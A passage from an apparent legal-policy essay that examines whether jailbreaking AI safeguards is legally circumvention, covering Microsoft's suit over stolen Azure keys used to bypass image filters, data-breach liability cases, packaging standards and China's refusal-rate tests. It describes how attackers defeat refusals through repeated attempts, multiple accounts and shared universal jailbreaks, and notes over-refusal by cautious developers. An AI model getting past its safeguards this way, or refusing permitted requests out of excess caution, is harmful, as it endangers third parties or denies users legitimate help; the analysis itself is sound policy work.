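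Perlmutter was more careful. She said fairly flatly that safeguards don't control access, but on jailbreak prompts she wrote only that the conduct in the record "does not seem to qualify" as circumvention. She called that record thin more than once. Her analysis covers good-faith research on online services, and she did not consider people who sell jailbreaks. She found that creating new accounts after a ban falls outside section 1201, but added that she was not approving it. Contract law and computer-misuse law still apply. A court may find her reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

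The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the Office in each round, had already disagreed in part. It supported the exemption in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). NTIA accepted that new accounts and rate limits raise no problem under section 1201. But it thought it was circumvention for a researcher to use a jailbreak to make a model reveal hidden instructions that its developer had trained it to keep secret. This is a good example because the instructions are a text that somebody wrote and that the user is not supposed to see.

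NTIA also wanted the Office to interpret the existing exemption for good-faith security research as covering at least some of this work. Perlmutter declined because nobody had asked to expand that exemption and it applies only to devices that the researcher lawfully acquired or has permission to test. NTIA later pointed out that the process could not address new problems before 2027. The next round has begun, and supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit their evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

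### Microsoft's suit over stolen keys

Two months after the Office refused the exemption, Microsoft tried to use section 1201 against people who were plainly not researchers. On December 19, 2024, it sued ten unnamed defendants in the Eastern District of Virginia (CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). The complaint was sealed until mid-January, and in February Microsoft named four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025)).

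Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of the allegations. Microsoft offers OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, to customers of its Azure cloud service and filters both the prompts and the images. In late July 2024 it noticed that someone was using customers' API keys, which turned out to be stolen, to make prohibited images. According to Microsoft, the defendants had built tools that used the keys, sold access with detailed instructions, and produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

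Most of this fits ordinary computer-misuse law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a protected computer without authorization. Microsoft alleged that only authenticated customers may use its Azure machines, that the defendants got in with stolen keys, and that investigating them cost well over the Act's $5,000 threshold. Microsoft also brought claims for racketeering, trespass, interference with its customers' contracts, and misuse of its trademark, which appeared in data attached to the images.

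The two anti-circumvention claims, one for breaking a lock and one for supplying the tools, took more ingenuity. Microsoft needed a copyrighted work, so it used its own software, including the programs that filter content. It described those filters as "creative models" that reflect "artistic and safety considerations". It identified the system that checks API keys as the lock, describing it almost exactly in the words of the statutory definition. It also briefly alleged that the defendants had bypassed the filters and so reached parts of the software that would otherwise have been closed. For each claim, Microsoft sought statutory damages on at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million at the statute's rates.

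Three of the unnamed defendants had allegedly used stolen access without making any image that broke Microsoft's rules, yet Microsoft brought the computer-misuse and lock-breaking claims against them too. The complaint's main theory, then, is that the defendants did wrong by getting in with someone else's key, which would have been just as wrong if the image generator had no filters. That theory does not cover a paying customer who jailbreaks the service with his own key.

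Even the stolen keys pose a difficulty, because although a key system is clearly an effective lock, a stolen key opens it in the normal way, as a borrowed password does. Microsoft also alleged that the defendants had manipulated the keys and the requests that carried them. Whether this is enough would depend on technical evidence that no court has yet tested.

Judge Michael Nachmanoff authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to a January 2025 report on Law360's docket page for *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* noted that the suit also led to the removal of a code repository. The early seizure order doesn't settle the anti-circumvention theory, because a judge can grant such an order if any of several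 claims looks strong enough, and the computer-misuse claim was by far the simplest.

No judge seems to have ruled on the theory since. One may never do so in this case, because the named defendants live abroad and have little reason to appear to argue about copyright. Microsoft had dropped its claims against an Illinois resident to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case. If the remaining defendants never appear, Microsoft could win by default without anyone having argued against the theory.

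### Testing the transfer, element by element

The definition of an effective lock requires a copyrighted work, a measure that controls access to it, and the authority of the work's owner. Refusal training does not easily meet any of these requirements.

When a model declines to explain how to make a poison, there is usually no existing document to protect, because the model would have to write the answer. American copyright also requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model produces by itself has no copyright for a lock to protect. A developer's best precedent is probably the *World of Warcraft* ruling, since the live game also existed only while someone was playing it. But the game company's staff had made the pictures and sounds that the live game combined, whereas nobody at an AI company has written the poison recipe.

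The developer could argue that the work is the model itself. Perlmutter noted that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright covers models, and that people who use one online may never gain access to it in the relevant sense, since they only send text to a server and get text back. Someone who has downloaded open weights already has the whole model, so training away its refusals gives them no new access.

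A refusal occasionally withholds an existing work. For example, models can reproduce song lyrics from their training text, and developers train them not to. But the lyrics belong to a songwriter or publisher, and the lock must operate with that owner's authority, which a developer that never had a license would struggle to show. The hidden instructions in NTIA's example are a better candidate because the developer may own them. Even there, refusal training doesn't require anything from the user, such as a password that would release the instructions to people entitled to read them. It makes one kind of answer less likely, which is closer to shaping new output than to controlling access.

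An output filter comes closer to being a lock, since it acts on a finished answer or image that it can hold back. Perlmutter's objection that it requires no "process" is also weaker than it looks. Google's SearchGuard requires very little of ordinary visitors and lets nearly all of them through, yet Reddit's claim over it has gone forward. A filter that inspects every answer before releasing it could be a process in much the same sense.

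But unlike SearchGuard, which controls access to posts that people have written, the filter controls access to something a machine has just made. If a generated image does have a human author, that author is more likely to be the user, who thought of it and kept revising the prompt, than the company. The user would then hold the authority that the statute requires, and the filter would be blocking an author's access to his own image.

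Microsoft's approach avoids this by treating the software as the protected work. But a blocked request runs the filtering software just as an accepted one does. A user who gets past the filter gains an image, but no more access to the filter's code than a user whose request was blocked.

Account controls are the only kind of safeguard that meets the definition fairly easily. The provider's software is probably copyrighted, at least in part, a password or key is "information", and the provider issues it as the owner of the software. A login that reserves a model's riskiest abilities for vetted users would also meet the definition. But proof of circumvention usually fails, because people get around account controls by stealing a key, borrowing an account or lying about who they are. A person who hacks the login system is liable, but computer-misuse law already makes that person liable.

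Section 1201 protects the login, which anyone with a credit card may be able to pass, but it probably doesn't protect the measures that stop a paying customer from making something dangerous. Computer-misuse law doesn't clearly protect those measures either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to information on a computer does not break the federal computer-misuse statute merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A jailbreaker with a valid account can make a similar argument.

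### Whether to extend the law

A legislature could close that gap with a statute that protects AI safeguards whether or not they guard a copyrighted work. The case for such a statute rests partly on deterrence, which Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) gives as an aim of the company's lawsuit. A universal jailbreak is a tool, as DeCSS was, and most people who use one could not have made it, so it makes sense to target the supplier. A ban on supplying the tool would also spare victims of AI misuse from having to prove who used it.

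Supporters can also use Judge Kaplan's argument for protecting breakable locks. They could say that if Congress protected a weak cipher to support DVD sales, it has a stronger reason to protect an imperfect filter that blocks requests for sexual images of real people or for help with a pathogen.

The threat of damages would not easily deter the defendants in Microsoft's case, however, because most of them live beyond the reach of American courts. The seizure of their website probably did more to deter them, and Microsoft could have asked for that without mentioning copyright.

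The main objection is that such a law could hinder safety research, because people find weaknesses in safeguards by trying to get past them, which the law would ban. At the statutory rates for copyright locks, a researcher who got past a safeguard 1,000 times could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Alger that section 1201 had often created "a chilling effect" among security researchers. A developer might also sue the person who exposed a weakness instead of fixing it.

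The evidence that section 1201 has already chilled AI research is weak. Perlmutter found no example of anyone abandoning a project because of it, and the record contained many jailbreak studies completed without trouble. The team that tested Ernie had worried about its account. NTIA was more willing to believe researchers who said the law made them hesitate. But Perlmutter discounted the fear largely because she thought the law didn't apply. If Congress made it apply, researchers would have good reason to be afraid.

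*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), which supporters of the exemption cited to the Office, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to close their accounts for doing the research. To keep the second promise from protecting anyone who merely claimed to be a researcher, an independent body could vet applicants in advance, or the company could give suspended users a fair appeal. The promise about accounts may matter more than the one about lawsuits, since the penalty researchers have actually faced is account closure.

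A promise not to sue would work well under a law like section 1201, where circumvention means acting without the owner's authority. If a company gives that authority in advance, bypassing its safeguards is not an offense. But the promise is voluntary, and the companies with the worst safeguards have the most to lose by making it. A legislature that banned bypassing safeguards would do better to put the safe harbor in the statute, with conditions such as reporting the flaw privately and not publishing the dangerous output.

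Even with a safe harbor, some difficulties would remain. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about letting researchers work on other people's servers without permission, because heavy use costs the provider money and could make free or cheap services harder to offer. Limiting the volume of use would address some of that concern. Without any safe harbor, I think the ban would do more harm than good, because developers would hear about fewer weaknesses while anonymous sellers abroad continued much as before.

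### What a finding for Microsoft would leave open

If a court accepted Microsoft's theory in full, including for the filters, the ruling would not help Microsoft much against a later suit by one of the celebrities in the images because, as with CSS, the court would not have had to decide whether the safeguards were any good.

Microsoft's own complaint contains material for that second case. In it, Microsoft explained that API keys are the default way to log in to most Azure services and are secure only as long as customers keep them secret. It advises customers with live products to switch to a different login method, or to monitor who has their keys and replace them regularly. None of this matters under section 1201, but in a negligence case the celebrity's lawyers would ask why Microsoft had made the weaker method the default, how quickly it could have noticed the theft, and whether better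 filters would have stopped the images even after the thieves had gained access. Microsoft would have to answer these questions, though it might have good answers.

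## Data breaches: why a successful attack does not by itself prove poor security

Organizations that lose personal data to hackers have faced similar questions for about twenty years. Courts in both the European Union and the United States ask whether the security was good enough for the risk, and a successful attack does not by itself prove that it wasn't. The two systems differ over which side has the burden of proof.

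### The hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency

On July 15, 2019, the media revealed that someone had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from them was online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known in the case as VB, asked for 1,000 leva, about €510. She said she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her, but she did not allege that any misuse had happened yet.

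The agency produced documents meant to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for a crime committed by outsiders. A Sofia court dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU answered them in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), usually known by its case number, C-340/21. According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), it was the court's first judgment specifically on the security rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

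Article 32 of the GDPR requires "controllers", the organizations that decide why and how to use personal data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to reach a level of security that suits the risk. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, how the controller uses the data, and how likely and severe the possible harm is. The article's examples include encryption and regular testing of whether the measures work. Article 24 adds that controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply, and must update their measures where necessary.

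### What a breach proves

The Bulgarian judges first asked whether a break-in by outsiders is enough to show that the security measures were not appropriate. The CJEU held that it is not. A duty to provide security "appropriate to the risk" implies that some risk will remain, and the regulation's preamble refers to mitigating risks rather than eliminating them. The court also pointed to the duty to demonstrate compliance, which would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach.

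The argument is even stronger for jailbreaks, because there are so many attempts. Suppose a safeguard breaks in one attempt out of 100,000, about 300 times better than the best rate in Gray Swan's November contest. A million independent attempts would produce about ten successes on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A safeguard that breaks in one attempt out of ten will also have failed by then. Since good and bad safeguards both end up with a jailbreak on record, a court can learn almost nothing about a safeguard's quality from the existence of one. It can learn far more from the break rate and how much each break unlocks.

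However, a national court, rather than the controller, decides whether the security was adequate. The court must first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then check whether the measures suited those risks. It must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what they achieved in practice. For an AI developer, a published safety policy would therefore count for less than the filter that was running when the user bypassed it.

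### Who has to prove it

VB won on the burden of proof, because the CJEU held that a controller sued for damages must prove that its security measures were appropriate. VB could hardly have inspected the tax agency's servers to prove that they were not. The court reasoned that putting the burden on controllers gives them an incentive to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its force if victims bore it instead.

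If neither side produces evidence about security, the controller loses on that issue. The claimant still has to show that she suffered damage and that the controller's failure caused it. Fear of future misuse can count as damage, but a court must check that the fear is well founded.

No single piece of evidence settles whether the security was appropriate. A national court need not always order an expert's report, since a recent review by an independent authority may provide enough evidence. It also cannot simply adopt an expert's conclusion. By the same logic, a developer could not end a lawsuit just by presenting a good score from an outside testing company.

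There is a good case for also putting the burden of proof on the developer when someone gets hurt after a jailbreak. The developer has the test results, the filter's logs and the dates of any warnings, while the victim has none of these. But a developer worried about losing in court can protect itself by refusing more requests, and the people it wrongly turns away are unlikely to sue, whereas a tax agency that overspends on security mostly wastes its own budget. A milder rule would make the developer hand over its records but leave the burden of proof with the victim. That would remove most of the unfairness while giving developers less reason to refuse every doubtful request.

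### When a criminal did it

The agency's other defense was that outsiders had committed the crime. The GDPR exempts a controller from liability if it proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU held that showing a hacker carried out the attack does not prove this, because the controller may have made the attack possible by neglecting its duties. The controller can still escape liability by proving that any neglect had no causal link to the damage. For example, if an agency had weak passwords but the hackers got in through an unrelated flaw that nobody knew about, the passwords would not make it liable.

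Applied to AI, this reasoning would prevent a developer from relying solely on the fact that the user broke its terms of service. If the developer argued that the user could have got the same help from another model, it would have to prove that this made its own failure irrelevant, not merely raise the possibility.

### Later cases in Europe

Britain has since left the EU, but its Court of Appeal took a similar view of the security duty in February 2026, in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, had fined the retailer DSG £500,000 over a 2017–18 hack that affected at least 14 million people (ICO, 2026). In most of the card records they reached, the hackers could see only a card number and an expiry date, according to Slaughter and May's *Identifiability in controllers hands is key outcome of the DSG Retail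 appeal*. The judges held that DSG had to protect the data whether or not the hackers could tell whose it was. Lord Justice Warby described the duty as one of taking proportionate steps, "not to guarantee a particular outcome", as quoted by Peykova (2026), in *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner [2026] EWCA Civ 140*.

The case arose under an older British statute, but Slaughter and May think the reasoning applies equally to the current one. That reasoning focuses on what data the company held before the attack. A comparable rule for AI would base the developer's duty on what its model could reveal, even if a particular jailbreaker lacked the skill to use the answer.

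European regulators continue to fine companies for poor security after breaches. Italy's data protection authority fined the telephone company Wind Tre €1.7 million in May 2026 over failures that affected more than 365,000 customers (European Data Protection Board, *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures*). In Sweden, intruders accessed records that the company Miljödata held on 2.2 million people and went unnoticed for three days. The Swedish regulator fined Miljödata SEK 1.8 million, less than one krona per person, and the company could still appeal (Rijo, 2026, *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*).

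Compensation could cost far more. If everyone affected by the Bulgarian breach had won the €510 that VB wanted, the total would have passed €3 billion. In August 2026 a CJEU judge, Ineta Ziemele, said on Latvian television that all 1.2 million victims of a data theft from the country's road traffic agency were entitled to compensation for moral harm and that the agency could have avoided the incident, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026). These were remarks to journalists rather than a ruling, and under C-340/21 the agency could try to prove in court that its security had been appropriate.

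### Wyndham and "reasonable" security

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies on an old law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It has used that law against companies with poor data security since 2005. Nearly all have settled, but the hotel company Wyndham contested its case in court.

Hackers got into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that hotels stored card details in readable text, and that at least one hotel's system used its developer's name, "micros", as both username and password. Wyndham allegedly took two months to notice the second intrusion, although the hackers reused malicious software from the first.

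In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the FTC's case proceed. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. For data security, the court treated this test as a cost-benefit analysis that compares the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security with the burden stronger security would place on consumers. Over-blocking would fit easily into this analysis because it also burdens consumers.

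Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The judges knew of no authority for this. A company can be liable for a foreseeable crime that it made easier, and Wyndham could hardly have called the second and third attacks unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets over banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket would not deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had fallen on its peels.

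Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. The Third Circuit accepted that there would be borderline cases but did not think this was one. The FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, and of leaving some customer files unencrypted. The judges thought that Wyndham, having already been hacked twice, should have found it "painfully clear" that it could lose such a case. The FTC had also published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices.

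The ruling came before trial, so the judges took the allegations as true and did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. Wyndham settled later that year. At trial, the FTC would have had to prove its case, whereas a European controller must itself prove that its security was good enough.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

The word "reasonable" works less well in an order telling a company what to do. LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy, and the program exposed a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the file to reach the FTC. An FTC judge dismissed the case for lack of proof that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial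 injury. The commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program for at least 20 years.

In 2018 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck the order down in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that this was unfair, but he objected that a court could not enforce the order. He imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of contempt because its program lacked some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable program doesn't need x, the FTC's expert would disagree, and the court could not tell from the order who was right. The FTC therefore could not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as contempt requires. If the court ordered x, the FTC might return to ask for y and then z, until the judge was managing LabMD's business.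 By contrast, an order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have been easy to enforce.

"Reasonable" can be a workable test for liability even if it works badly in an order. A judge deciding who should pay for past harm may face the same disagreement between experts, but that judge considers one completed set of events, usually under a lower standard of proof, and doesn't have to tell the company how to behave for the next 20 years.

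A court that ordered an AI developer to "maintain reasonable safeguards against jailbreaks" might face Tjoflat's objection. It would do better to order monthly tests against a specified set of attacks and repair of any reported universal jailbreak within a fixed number of days. This order would become outdated as attackers changed their methods, so the court or the regulator would have to revise it openly and periodically.

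### Tapplock and the "unbreakable" lock

A company can also face legal action over what it promises about its security. The Canadian company Tapplock sold internet-connected padlocks that opened with a fingerprint, and advertised them as "Bold. Sturdy. Secure." with an "unbreakable design". A researcher opened one within seconds by unscrewing the back panel, according to the FTC, and others found flaws in the app that exposed users' accounts and the locations of their locks. ZwillGen's *Not So Safe and Secure* (2020) points out that the FTC's case began with these researchers' findings, not with a breach.

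The FTC accused Tapplock of two counts of deception, for claiming that its locks were secure and that it took reasonable precautions with users' data. FTC official Andrew Smith said the company had "failed to even test" whether its locks were secure. In a 2020 settlement, Tapplock agreed to stop misrepresenting its security and to set up a security program with staff training at least once a year and an outside assessment every two years, according to the National Law Review. The program resembles the one in the LabMD order, but because Tapplock agreed to it, no court had to decide whether the terms were specific enough.

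Under a test like the one in the DVD case, a padlock that takes a screwdriver to break might well count as effective, because it stays shut in ordinary use. But passing that test would not help a company that had called the padlock unbreakable. An AI developer would be unwise to claim that nobody can jailbreak its model. It would be safer publishing how often attacks succeeded in a named test, provided it reports the figure honestly and explains what the test left out.

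A general disclaimer may not help a company much. Wyndham's privacy policy warned that "guaranteed security" does not exist, but it also described encryption and firewalls that the company allegedly didn't use. The FTC included a deception claim in its case.

A company can avoid this approach by promising nothing, and the approach does little for people who never dealt with the company. Someone who buys a padlock may rely on the advertisement, but someone poisoned by a person who used a jailbroken model has probably never read the developer's safety claims.

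### How far the comparison with jailbreaks goes

Jailbreaks resemble data breaches in the ways most relevant to the CJEU's first holding. The attackers can be skilled, they change their methods when defenses improve, and no defense stops every attack. But the tax agency's hackers had no right to be in its computers, whereas a jailbreaker is often a customer with a valid account who sends requests like everyone else. This makes an attack harder to recognize. It also lets the developer monitor accounts and limit access, which would not have helped the tax agency, and a court should ask whether the developer did so.

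A more recent European case, *Russmedia*, is closer to this situation. In August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site claiming that a woman was offering sexual services, and included her photographs and telephone number without her permission (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). According to the IDPC, Malta's privacy regulator, the site removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but by then it had appeared elsewhere. In December 2025, the CJEU (2025) held that the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has consented or another exception applies.

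According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, the court considered the risk very high where users can post anonymously about other people, and required operators to build in the measures from the design stage. Operators must also take steps against copying, though Conventus Law notes that the judges did not specify which steps would be enough. The duty is again to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", so if a user fooled an operator's good check, the operator could presumably defend itself as the tax agency did. The ruling concerns personal data, though, so it might apply to an AI service that produces false claims about a real woman, but not to one that explains how to make a poison.

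Victims of most dangerous uses of AI have no equivalent right to compensation. The tax agency held VB's data and owed her a duty under the GDPR. A developer cannot know in advance who might be hurt by someone using a jailbroken model, and those victims would have to rely on more general law such as negligence, which is also at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*. American consumer law is somewhat flexible about who counts as a consumer. The FTC treated the patients in LabMD's file as consumers even though their doctors were the ones who had used the laboratory. It is less clear that the FTC could do the same for a bystander injured by someone else's use of a chatbot. Causation is also more complicated, because a jailbreaker who gets instructions for a weapon still has to build and use it.

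Jailbreaks also differ in scale. Wyndham's bad passwords exposed Wyndham's customers, but any user of a model can use the same universal jailbreak to harm anyone. The possible harm is therefore larger, which justifies spending more on prevention in a cost-benefit analysis. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also repair it for every user at once, so a court should look closely at what the developer did in the days after it learned of the jailbreak. A developer that leaves a known universal jailbreak open for months is in much the same position as Wyndham after the second attack. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to take nearly all of its precautions before release.

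## Child-resistant packaging, age checks and China's refusal tests: standards that allow some failure

In the data breach cases, courts decided afterward whether a company's security had been good enough. Regulators can set the required level in advance, and some have stated how much failure they will accept. In the United States, a medicine bottle can count as child-resistant even if one child in five opens it during the test. Under China's standard for generative AI, a chatbot can answer one in twenty of the test questions it should refuse and still pass. The British regulator for online age checks requires them to be "highly effective", but its guidance gives no pass rate.

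### A bottle that some children can open

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers household products that could poison a small child, including aspirin, lye, turpentine, antifreeze and most oral prescription drugs. It requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time and not difficult for normal adults to use properly. Congress added that this "does not mean packaging which all such children cannot open". Congress thus wrote into the statute the principle that one failure doesn't prove the protection was inadequate, which the CJEU later had to infer from the word "appropriate".

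The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administers the Act, may not prescribe a particular cap design. Instead, it sets a test in sections 1700.15 and 1700.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging*.

The test begins with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. They work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester gives each child an identical package, asks the child to try to open it, and waits up to five minutes. The children may bang or pry at the package, talk, and watch each other. The tester can encourage a child who gives up but can't offer a reward or call the test a game.

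If either child hasn't opened the package, the tester opens another one in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. Both children then get another five minutes, and if either hasn't tried using their teeth, the tester says that they may.

To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children during the first five minutes and at least 80% over the full ten. If the result for the first 50 children is unclear, the tester adds more children in groups of 50, up to a total of 200.

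| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass | Fail | Openings in full 10 minutes: pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

With 200 children, the limits are exactly 15% and 20%. With 50, they are much tighter, at 6% and 10%, because a bad package can easily pass a small test by chance.

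The rule also takes account of how much a child gets out. If pills come in individual pockets, the test counts a failure only when a child reaches more than eight, or enough to seriously harm a 25-pound child if that is fewer. For certain furniture polishes, the CPSC also limits the flow, so that a child who opens the bottle can pour out no more than two milliliters at a time. A test of AI safeguards could use a threshold like the one for pills and count a jailbreak as a failure only if it produced enough help to matter. That would stop a trivial, narrow jailbreak from counting as much as a universal one.

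### The adults who have to get in

A bottle that nobody could open would pass the children's test, so the CPSC tests adults too. It uses 100 people aged 50 to 70, half of them 60 or older. Each has five minutes to open a package using only the printed instructions, and then one minute to open and properly close an identical one. At least 90% must do both. People who fail the five-minute test and also can't open two ordinary containers don't count toward the total.

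Adults aged 18 to 45 used to do this test, until CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with the older group. The change was partly for convenience and partly for safety. Ann Brown, then CPSC chair, told Packaging World that adults leave caps off if they find them too hard to use, which removes the protection. Over-blocking by an AI model could backfire in a similar way. If a well-protected model keeps refusing a chemistry teacher's questions, the teacher may switch to an unfiltered open-weight model and keep using it.

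The law also makes an exception for elderly and disabled people. A manufacturer may sell one size of a product in an ordinary package if it also supplies the product in a child-resistant package and labels the ordinary one "This Package for Households Without Young Children". Nobody checks whether the buyer has children, but an AI developer that reserves its riskiest abilities for vetted users can be stricter, because it can verify who they are.

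A safeguard that a fifth of testers defeat can still do a lot of good. According to the CPSC's consent form for adult testers, child-resistant packages on prescription medicines alone may have saved more than 350 children's lives since 1974.

### China's question banks

China has applied the same two-sided approach to chatbots. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts its cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps the same pass rates.

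In China's refusal tests, a chatbot's provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, and updates them at least once a month. The tester draws at least 300 questions at random from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of the others. In a separate test of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks.

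The permitted questions cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. Many are close to forbidden topics, so a chatbot can't pass by declining to discuss politics. The standard's main text also tells providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, but says that "all other questions shall be answered". A chatbot that refuses too much therefore falls short of the standard even if it never produces anything harmful.

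The forbidden questions must cover 17 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to discriminating by age, but making weapons is not one of them. TC260-003 told providers to watch for AI that might help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass rate for this. A high refusal score is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone produce a pathogen.

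The score also depends partly on which questions are sampled. A model that refuses 93% of such questions overall has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. TC260-003 allowed providers to do the assessment themselves, so a company that narrowly failed could presumably draw another sample and try again.

These numbers have modest formal legal force. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one. The 90% figure is in its main text, but the 95% and 5% figures, which TC260-003 had listed among its requirements, are now in an appendix marked "for Reference". Even under TC260-003, a provider that missed a target could report this and explain how it planned to comply. However, according to its introduction, the new standard supports the filing and registration of AI services that can influence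 public opinion, so a company that needs officials to accept its filing has good reason to meet the numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard while Chinese AI companies are competing so fiercely.

Neither document sets a pass rate for jailbreaks. The national standard tells providers to monitor what users type for injection attacks and other malicious input. The assessor checks this by reading documents to see whether the provider has a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks and logs, and doesn't have to attack the model. A careful provider would probably include jailbreaks in its test questions, but the standard doesn't require it. The 95% figure may therefore describe only how often a model refuses people who ask openly, which is closer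 to the "ordinary operation" of a DVD lock than to a measure of how often people break it.

### What 95% means when an attacker can try again

Suppose, generously, that a model refused 95% of attempts to get past its safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 5% for one attempt, about 51% for 14 and about 90% for 45 attempts, which an attacker could make in an evening.

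At a refusal rate of 99%, an attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success and 230 for a 90% chance. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% therefore requires the attacker to make about five times as many attempts. That is an obstacle for someone typing by hand, but not for someone with a program that sends thousands of requests.

Limiting the number of attempts may be more useful. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. With a 95% refusal rate, three attempts give an attacker about a 14% chance of success, and five give about 23%. The national standard keeps such limits but lets each provider choose and announce the number. But an attacker can raise the chance to 92% by using ten accounts with five attempts on each, and an attempt counts toward the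 limit only if the provider's filter recognizes it.

Assuming that attempts are independent is a simplification, and it can be wrong in either direction. At one extreme, a model might always refuse 95% of forbidden questions and always answer the other 5%. Someone who wanted the answer to one particular question would then have a 5% chance of getting it, however many times they asked. Another model might answer any forbidden question at random on 5% of attempts, so someone who kept asking would almost always get an answer. Both models would get about the same score on a test that asks each question once.

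In practice, attackers also learn from their failures and share what they find. If 1,000 strangers each make one attempt at a 5% success rate, about 50 will succeed. Once one of the 50 posts a method that works reliably, the other 950 no longer face the 95% refusal rate that the tester accurately measured before the method was public.

The packaging test handles retrying and sharing better. It counts children rather than attempts, so a child who twists the cap a hundred times in ten minutes and gets it off once counts as a failure. Halfway through, a tester shows the child how to open the package, and the rest of the test measures how much protection remains.

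A similar test for AI would measure the share of skilled testers who got past the safeguards within a fixed number of hours, both before and after seeing the jailbreaks already circulating. Counting people instead of attempts can change the result greatly. In the Gray Swan contest, fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded, but about a quarter of the participants did.

The packaging thresholds would be too lenient for the worst uses of AI. A child who opens a bottle of aspirin doesn't intend harm, may have a parent nearby, and can't spread the method widely to other children. A regulator could reasonably accept a 20% failure rate for packaging and still reject a 1% failure rate for safeguards against a universal jailbreak that helps people make chemical weapons.

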